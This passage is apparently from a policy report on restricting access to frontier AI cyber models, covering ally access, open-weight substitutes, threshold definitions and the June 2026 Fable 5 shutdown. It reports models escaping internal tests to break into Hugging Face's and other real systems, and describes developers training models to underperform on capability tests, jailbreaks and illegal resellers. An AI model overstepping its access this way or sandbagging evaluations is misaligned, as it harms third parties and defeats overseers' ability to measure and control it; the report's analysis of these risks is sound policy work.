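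| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Yes, because somebody has to choose and run the replacement |

The best open-weight replacements tend to be Chinese. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack against a weakly defended company network. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. K3 is therefore a serious fallback, but weaker than the best closed models. It is also hard to run, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips.

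Dependence on Chinese models is already common outside Europe. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to African and Latin American customers, according to RUSI. The Chinese government gains influence from this, which gives it a reason to keep the weights open. It might stop if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests, or if the models became good enough that it wanted to keep them to itself. It was reportedly considering doing so in July. The US government could also interfere with access. That month, after reports that it might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association wrote to US officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies to argue for continued access.

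Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves, keep enough chips to run them, and regularly practise switching to them. A government would still have to test the model for hidden weaknesses, and after a Chinese ban it couldn't count on getting fixes from the developer.

### Pooling money and people

Countries that can't afford a frontier model alone might manage it together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers published a similar plan in 2025. They warn that countries without their own models or chips will have to choose between "dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

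The EU is planning four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. One American data centre, Colossus 2, already has around 550,000. In June the European Commission proposed a wider technology package with a target of €422 billion over ten years, without settling how to finance it. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.

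Pooling also creates a new gatekeeper. Britain helped pay for Galileo, but when it left the EU it lost access to the encrypted signal reserved for governments. It then studied building its own system but dropped the plan in 2020. A shared model would need rules for members that leave or quarrel with the others.

Belfield's 2024 proposal would include the United States, which has most of the expertise. America and its allies would train frontier models together in secure facilities, so the allies would be partners instead of customers. That would give them a stronger claim to the models than any supply contract, but Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

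Training people is useful whichever of these plans a country chooses. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, which may make it easier for other countries to keep their own. But graduates will leave if they can't get enough chips to do their research at home.

### The risk of leakage

The US government can reply that every additional customer gives attackers another way in. Suppose each organisation with access to Heron has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account to a hostile intelligence service. With 20 organisations, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, if the risks are independent. With 200 organisations, it is about 87%. These figures are invented, but they show why officials might refuse to extend access even to allies who are as careful as Americans.

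Allies also spy on each other. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found flaws in classified US systems within hours during a government test. An allied intelligence service with the same model could look for those flaws too. This helps explain why officials wanted to repair their own systems before reopening foreign access.

Closer monitoring would reduce the risk, but it can intrude on the customer. The heise article *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that one question in ENISA's negotiations was how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend. European officials are unlikely to want an American company to see everything their agency is testing.

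The calculation for Heron also applies to American customers, so the risk of leakage is a reason to limit the number of customers and require good security, but only partly a reason to prefer Americans. Excluding allies can also hurt the United States. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pointed out at the G7 that American and European financial systems are connected, so a flaw that a bank in Frankfurt fails to find could also harm its partners in New York.

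The risk of leaks is a much stronger argument against giving allies Heron's weights than against giving them API access, because the developer could close a stolen account but couldn't recall a stolen copy of the model. The United States could therefore offer API access to allied defenders at fairly low risk, but it would keep the power to cut off that access, which the allies wanted to avoid.

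## Where to draw the line around the top tier

Every position that allows control, whether through an export order or an agreement to supply allies, needs to define the models it covers. Lawmakers and companies have proposed four main criteria: the amount of computing used to train a model, its dangerous capabilities, how it ranks against the best current model, and the size of its developer.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires officials reviewing the definitions in the state's AI safety law to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It also matters how easily developers can get around a definition and how well it remains suitable over time.

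| Measure | Who can check it | When the developer knows | How to get round it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and its data centre; outsiders can only estimate | Before training | Train a small model on a larger one's answers | Dangerous models slip under the line |
| Dangerous capability | Skilled testers with access to the model | After training | Make the model do badly on the test | More models cross the line each year |
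| Rank | Anyone, once the models are on sale | At release, until a competitor changes it | Keep the best model in-house | Always covers something, dangerous or not |
| Developer size | Accountants and tax officials | Before training | Let a small or new company supply the model | Small companies become able to build dangerous models |

### How a compute threshold ages

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, as does California's existing safety law, SB 53. Toh and Jain note that the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that, 10^25.

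The same number of operations produces more capability every year because developers find better training methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a sixth of its previous level each year. Woodward and Rogoyski use a slower estimate, in which the computing needed halves every eight months.

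| Operations needed for the same capability | Sixfold gain a year | Halving every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

At the faster rate, a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below even the European threshold after about 15 months. A small developer might have to wait longer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so gains measured at the frontier may overstate what someone can do with less computing.

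A threshold of 10^26 training operations already misses some leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure includes the training that follows the first long run on text, so counting that later training, as the FRONTIER Act does, would not bring those models over the threshold. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable could still be above it, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

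If even one Claude model is above the line of 10^26 operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer under the bill. But the safety reports and the emergency power apply only to frontier models, so neither would apply when Anthropic sells its other models. A company whose models all stay below the line would not be a frontier developer, however large its revenue.

The bill tells the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set the threshold where it best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that don't, taking better algorithms into account. But it lets the Under Secretary only raise the threshold, not lower it. The bill requires a review at least every two years, and in two years the computing needed for a given capability could fall by a factor of 36.

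The bill's sponsors may have been more worried about covering too many models. Since 2010, the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, according to Our World in Data. If that continues, the largest new models will stay far above 10^26, and many ordinary ones will cross it. A fixed line can therefore cover harmless models that took a lot of computing, and it can also miss dangerous ones that took little. Congress could solve half the problem by letting officials raise or lower the line. Epoch AI, a research organisation, already combines capability scores with computing data to estimate how much AI progress comes from better software. Officials could use such estimates to adjust the line.

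California's law is no easier to update. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed this power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Legislators would then have to pass a new law to make those changes.

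### Counting the operations

Outsiders can't reliably check a developer's figure for training compute. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a company doesn't publish a figure, researchers estimate it, for instance from the hardware used and how long it ran. Their highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They have no figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, and Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. A regulator with access to data-centre records could check compute much more reliably.

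A developer can also keep a model under the line by distillation. Suppose Heron's developer spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model that it never sells, then uses that model's answers to train a smaller one with 4 × 10^25. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the computing used for a model's original training and later changes, but doesn't mention the computing used for another model that supplied the training data. The smaller model could be nearly as good at finding software flaws and still fall outside the definition.

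The same counting rule might cover some companies by accident. If the Toronto firm downloads an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it slightly, the total is still above 10^26. It is unclear whether the firm has "trained" a frontier model and become a frontier developer. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have addressed this by covering a fine-tuned version only if the fine-tuning passed a separate computing threshold and cost more than $10 million.

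OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects what the computing achieved, so better algorithms wouldn't make this limit obsolete as quickly as one based on the amount of computing. But Kaplan notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could use that stage to make a model much better at attacking software without changing its pretraining loss.

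### Testing for dangerous capability

A capability test measures the danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one such test for biological weapons risk. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of making a weapon, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Someone then has to decide how large an increase is too much.

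Capability evaluations give results only after the developer has spent most of the training budget, and those results depend on the testers' skill. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned that these evaluations were "not on track" for the role policymakers expected them to play. A developer that wants a low score can give the model weak tools during the test, or train it to fail the kinds of task the developer expects the test to include.

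A test also stops showing which new models are more capable once they all score close to the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The best model scored 43.9% when the exam came out in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% unless it has seen the answer key.

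Developers defend a release by arguing that the model's abilities stay below some dangerous level. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that they are losing the means to show this, and suggests testing models on problems nobody has solved yet.

Even with perfect tests, a fixed capability line would cover more models every year. If training a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and efficiency improves sixfold a year with chip prices unchanged, it will cost about $2.8 million in two years. The line would still identify the dangerous models, but officials might have to supervise hundreds of developers instead of five.

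### A secret test or a public one

Executive Order 14409 draws the line by capability but keeps the test classified. Because the test questions are secret, Heron's developer can't train the model to fail them, and attackers can't learn from them which methods of attack worry the government most.

The drawback is that the developer can't plan. It may promise customers a May launch, then learn in April that Heron is a covered frontier model. The order in the Federal Register lets developers ask earlier whether a model is covered but doesn't guarantee them a full answer, so the developer may not learn which ability made Heron a covered model or how to change it so that it no longer is.

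Repeated questions would also weaken the secrecy. On a scale of 100 points, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to locate a hidden threshold, because each answer halves the range. Heron's developer could submit seven versions of differing strength if its own tests closely matched the government's. Officials could prevent this by limiting requests, but then honest developers would get less warning.

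A better compromise would be to publish the standard and keep the questions secret, as examiners do. OpenAI's own rules publicly describe the "Critical" level without giving away the test. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. With a published standard, Heron's developer could at least prepare for the level it expected to reach.

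### Rank and company size

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government tests of "frontier-defining models" before release. The White House framework reportedly refers to "state-of-the-art" models. Both phrases suggest a line based on rank, without specifying how close to the best model a new one has to be to qualify.

Suppose a government controls every model within five points of the leader on a general capability index. A model called Heron scores 150 and the leader scores 152, so the rule covers Heron. If a competitor then releases a model that scores 158, the rule no longer covers Heron, even though Heron is as capable as before. A rank rule never goes out of date, and it keeps the number of controlled models small, which helps a government with few testers. But because it doesn't measure danger, it would control the best model even if that model were harmless,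 and stop controlling a dangerous one once the leader was more than five points ahead.

A model's rank also depends on which models the rule counts. If it counts only models on sale, a company can keep its best one for internal use, where outsiders can't score it. And a general index could give a modest score to a specialised model that is excellent at attacking banks.

Company size is much easier to establish. SB 53 places its heavier duties on frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, with no computing threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

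A company's size is a better guide to whether it can afford an audit than to whether its model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act counts a company's affiliates, so a large developer can't escape by splitting itself up. But the bill's heavier duties also depend on revenue, so a start-up that had spent $3 billion on training and sold nothing would face only the lightest duties. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Including every company seems reasonable for simple duties such as reporting accidents, but would be hard to justify for a licence or a 30-day review.

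### The exemption for open models

The White House framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Three people familiar with it told Politico in August that it would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The exemption would cover a growing group of cheaper models, many of them Chinese, that did not yet match the best American ones.

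There are practical reasons to leave open models out of the review. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer for an American review, and if open models stay well behind the most capable models, leaving them out reduces safety only slightly.

But an exemption based on how a company releases a model ignores what the model can do. If an open model caught up with Heron, the government would review Heron, whose developer can monitor customers and switch it off, but not the open model, which nobody can recall. Heron's developer could even avoid the review by publishing the weights. Few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a review, but a rule shouldn't reward the release that is hardest to reverse.

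A capability limit would fit the government's aims better. Officials could publish a capability level, leave open models below it alone, and ask to test any model above it before its developer released the weights. They still couldn't control foreign developers, but they could apply one standard to American ones.

### The model, its safeguards or a single capability

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, so a rule that classifies weights puts both in the top tier. If the rule classifies the model together with its safeguards, only Mythos belongs there. Fable would then enter the tier whenever somebody found a serious jailbreak and leave once Anthropic had fixed it.

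Developers' own rules combine the two approaches. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these rules define dangerous capabilities as those that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A tester therefore has to measure the model with its safeguards off, then judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a particular release.

The unprotected model matters even if no customer uses it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models were running in an internal test with reduced safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. A rule that covered only the finished product would have missed them. But a broader definition isn't enough without suitable duties. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials decided the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold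 for reporting.

A model's tier can also depend on the tools around it. Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers questions, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create further agents. They assign a system to the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates. So Heron might be in the middle tier as a chatbot but in the top one as an agent that works for days without supervision. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a new report if it makes a "substantial modification" after launch, which can include opening a model to fine-tuning or releasing its weights.

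Controlling a single capability, such as writing working attack code, would affect the fewest users. But it depends on classifiers that can tell such requests from ordinary programming, and it works only while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers.

The most workable approach is probably for officials to test the unprotected model to decide whether it belongs in the top tier, then set conditions for each version according to its safeguards. The developer could then sell Heron to the general public with a strong filter and provide it to vetted hospitals without one. If the developer wanted to publish the weights, officials would have to judge the model as if it had no safeguards.

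### How a model leaves the tier

Executive Order 14409 sets out how officials designate a covered frontier model but not when they should end the designation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model stops meeting the definition only if officials raise the computing threshold, and a change takes at least 180 days to come into force. A model from 2026 could therefore stay covered long after much better ones were freely available.

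The obvious time to release Heron is when other suppliers offer the same capability without conditions. US export regulations already apply a similar test, called foreign availability, to some controls. The test is met if a product of comparable quality is actually available from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. For AI, quantity would include the hardware needed to run the model. An open model that needs 64 specialised chips, as Kimi K3 does, is available to a foreign intelligence service but hardly to a lone criminal.

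One careless release could then free every similar model from restrictions. If a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that matches Heron, the developers of Heron and all similar models can demand the same exemption. The FRONTIER Act avoids this because its exemption for public information does not cover what other AI models can provide. But if officials can never consider competitors' models, they may keep restricting Heron when doing so no longer protects anyone.

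A time limit would help. Heron's designation could lapse after six months unless officials showed that it was still well ahead of any publicly available model. They could also end it early if hospitals and banks had fixed the flaws Heron can find, or if its developer had built much better safeguards. Officials should record their reasons for releasing a model from the tier, because it might have to go back in. If new tools later let Heron break into well-protected networks, the tests that justified its release would no longer reflect what it could do.

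## Whether restricting access reduces harm

Keeping Heron in the top tier protects people only if Heron would let attackers do something they can't do with the tools they already have, the restriction keeps it away from them, and defenders repair their systems before other suppliers catch up.

Let H be the number of break-ins per month if attackers could use Heron freely, S the number if they used their best substitute instead, and q the share of attackers who get Heron despite the restriction. The restriction then prevents (1 − q) × (H − S) break-ins a month. It also causes D break-ins a month by keeping Heron from defenders who would have used it to protect themselves.

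Suppose H is 100, S is 70, q is 0.2 and D is 10. The restriction prevents 24 break-ins and causes 10, a net reduction of 14. If a competitor starts selling a model that raises S to 95, the restriction prevents only 4 break-ins. D would also fall, because the excluded defenders could buy the competitor's model. Nobody knows the real values, but there is some evidence about each.

### What the newest models add

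The strongest evidence of added danger comes from a British government test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. AISI spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in an earlier network, but it left none in Zero Energy.

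| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of those completed | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its networks before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both.

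The test conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the network had automated security controls but no security team to respond. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker who had already broken in would. AISI plans to test break-ins from outside the network separately. The network had no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access.

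The missing security team may matter most, because defenders might have noticed an intruder that spent 15 hours on their network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC found in March that attacks by the AI models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

AISI has tried Zero Energy only on OpenAI's models so far, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The test shows a large jump between two generations of OpenAI models, but it doesn't directly measure how far ahead they are of the models attackers can get elsewhere.

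Other tests show a smaller jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports on tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a standard test of writing attack code but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

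The choice of test can also hide differences between models. The consultancy Booz Allen found that American, Chinese, open and closed models all scored near the maximum on a flaw its testers had planted, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. All nine frontier models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. Adding cheap supporting software also removed the differences between models that Booz Allen had first measured. Restricting the best model may therefore achieve less if attackers can give a weaker one better tools.

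### How good the substitutes are

Restricting one company's model protects people only as long as its competitors are behind or have safeguards that work, because another closed developer can supply a substitute. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April, when it was the only model to have completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to complete it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

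Open-weight models are more worrying as substitutes for restricted models because nobody can recall them. The July assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 used two main tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The most serious result is running any code on the target. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives the American models' average score on ExploitBench, and The Decoder confirms that neither Chinese model achieved the most serious result. The second test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

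| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading American models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 succeeded completely in one of ten attempts, on a network that, like Zero Energy, had no active defenders. The testers called their results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating is uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

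The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the table shows how the models compare for someone who has got past those safeguards or never faced them. An ordinary customer of a closed model doesn't get all of that capability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, so a criminal with no special access may find it more useful than a stronger closed model that refuses to help.

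Moonshot tried to limit this danger in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from its training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the material therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor. If this test is comparable to ExploitBench, on which K3 scored 32%, K3.1 Pro with the material removed did slightly better than the leading American models had in July.

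Much of a model's skill at attacking software probably comes from its general ability to write and understand code, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model received far more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task. Removing enough training data to make such a model harmless might also make it much worse at programming.

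### How far open models trail

Researchers estimate how far an open-weight model lags by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the time between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate, which uses an index that combines several cyber tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) look at general ability.

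| Estimate by | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Combined cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can handle | Open models in general | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

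AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber ability for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Barry's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 doesn't suggest that it has kept narrowing, although Epoch AI uses different tests. These estimates suggest that the best open model is further behind the frontier in cyberattacks than in general ability. Anyone who uses a general index to decide how long to restrict a cyber model might therefore end the restriction too early.

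OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, as these estimates suggest, people will be able to download an open model with similar cyber skills between early January and early April 2027. This forecast is rough and could be too early or too late. AISI warns that the past lag doesn't show whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

A few months help some defenders more than others. That is plenty of time to patch a browser that updates itself, but very little for a hospital that has to test each update on its scanners, or a power company that can stop its plant only once a year.

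Once open models catch up, attacks may also become cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with either Claude model, so each attempt wouldn't need to be as likely to succeed.

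### Whether restrictions keep attackers out

Safeguards are the only thing stopping most GPT-6.2 Astra customers from using it as AISI did. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths.

That is a large improvement, although an attacker can keep trying until the model answers. But a complete attack usually takes many steps, and each forbidden request gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. OpenAI says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. How well the restriction works therefore depends on monitoring as well as refusals, and a refusal rate doesn't measure monitoring.

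Attackers can also get access to closed models through resellers. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with API access from illegal resellers. A reseller passes other people's requests through its own account, so the developer may have verified a customer who isn't the real user.

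The same report suggests that most of these attacks don't need a top-tier model. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker didn't already have. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Restricting Mythos or Astra would do little about such attacks, though it might still prevent rarer and more serious ones.

Restricting customers' access also can't prevent accidents inside the companies that build the models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. No outside customer was involved. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a substantial share of the near-term danger comes from how organisations deploy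 and contain their models, and that regulators give this too little attention compared with the terms of public release.

### What defenders do with a head start

Limited releases have helped defenders find serious software flaws. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The security company MindFort writes that GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws in pre-release testing, and that OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers.

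Software makers are also fixing far more flaws than before. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were repairing hundreds in a single update. He also said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But these totals don't show how many fixes came from models on limited release, and some may have come from publicly available models or from people working without AI.

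A software fix protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. Suppose Heron's trusted partners find 1,000 flaws during a four-month limited release, and software makers publish fixes for 800. A typical hospital installs 60% of these fixes, or 480. When everyone gets Heron, the hospital still has 520 of the flaws. Fixes exist for 320 of them, and the hospital may be worse off than if nobody had found those 320, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw.

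In this example, the hospital would gain more from faster updates than from a better search. It would have closed 48 more flaws if the partners had found 10% more, and 240 more if it had installed 90% of the available fixes instead of 60%. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect the immediate problem is that frontier models already find ordinary flaws faster than organisations can repair them. If so, lengthening the limited release would help only if organisations used the extra time to install updates.

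The NCSC's advice is consistent with this. Its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to get ready for updates that would correct decades of neglected weaknesses. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the agency urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install urgent fixes within hours.

Attackers may benefit more than defenders from early access to the same model. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An intruder may not care if an AI agent crashes a hospital's server, but the hospital has to check that an agent's repair won't interrupt patient care. A head start gives the hospital time to do this while fewer attackers have the model.

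Restricting access also has a downside when it excludes defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June, businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. The loss of Mythos 5 is harder to justify as protection than the loss of Fable 5, because Anthropic had already vetted the teams that used Mythos 5. Cutting them off reduced harm only if an attacker was among them or had stolen one of their accounts, as officials reportedly suspected.

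Nobody has published a count of the flaws that these teams failed to find or fix during the shutdown. Some teams could have switched to other models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off, according to The Decoder. So the substitutes that weaken a restriction also help defenders who don't have access to the most capable models.

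### Comparing harm with and without a restriction

All the tests described here measure what a model can do in a simulation or on a chosen set of flaws. None compares real attacks with and without restrictions on a model. Counts of attacks and updates don't provide that comparison either.

In early November, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though software makers were fixing record numbers of them. Safeguards and limited releases may have kept the most dangerous tools from attackers. Attackers may also have been slow to adopt AI, or victims may not have noticed the break-ins yet. Later that month, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The timing alone doesn't show that Astra was responsible, since the agency pointed to open models and illegal resellers.

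The June shutdown was a poor natural experiment. It lasted less than three weeks, while victims can take months to discover a break-in. Everyone lost Fable at the same time, so there was no similar group of organisations that kept it to compare against. Attackers and defenders could both use other models during the shutdown.

A staged release could provide better evidence. If 400 equally qualified hospitals applied for Heron and its developer could support only 200 at first, the developer could choose those 200 at random and give the rest access three months later. Researchers could then estimate how much early access helps defenders by comparing how many known flaws each group had left unfixed and how often attackers broke in.

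Comparing the two groups would not show how much harm the restriction prevents by keeping Heron from attackers, because attackers could target either group with whatever model they had. To measure that, investigators would have to establish which model each intruder used, how the intruder got it, and whether a weaker one would have been enough. An intruder who runs an open-weight model on private servers leaves no records with a developer, so investigators would know least about the models used in place of Heron.

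## What conditional access does to developers and customers

Restricting Heron would cost money whether or not it stopped any attacks. Heron's developer and the cloud companies that resell the model would lose sales. The Toronto firm would have to find another model for its security scanner or suspend the service. If it suspended the service, the hospitals would lose their scans, even though they have no contract with Heron's developer.

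Customers can lose a model suddenly, get it later than their competitors, have to exclude some staff or offices from using it, or have to spend money proving that they qualify. All four happened to some extent in June 2026, but the sudden loss of Fable 5 is by far the best documented.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic had a few hours' warning. A source at the company told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. Users lost access to Fable about nine hours later. According to Infosecurity Magazine, thousands of organisations lost access without warning and without being told when it would return.

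The cloud companies that resold the models had to withdraw them too. Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its AI service, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Foundry service and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot also lost Fable. Existing sessions began to fail, and new requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

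| Customers | What they lost | When it came back |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Anthropic's own apps and API | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock customers | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot users | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| A set of US organisations | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
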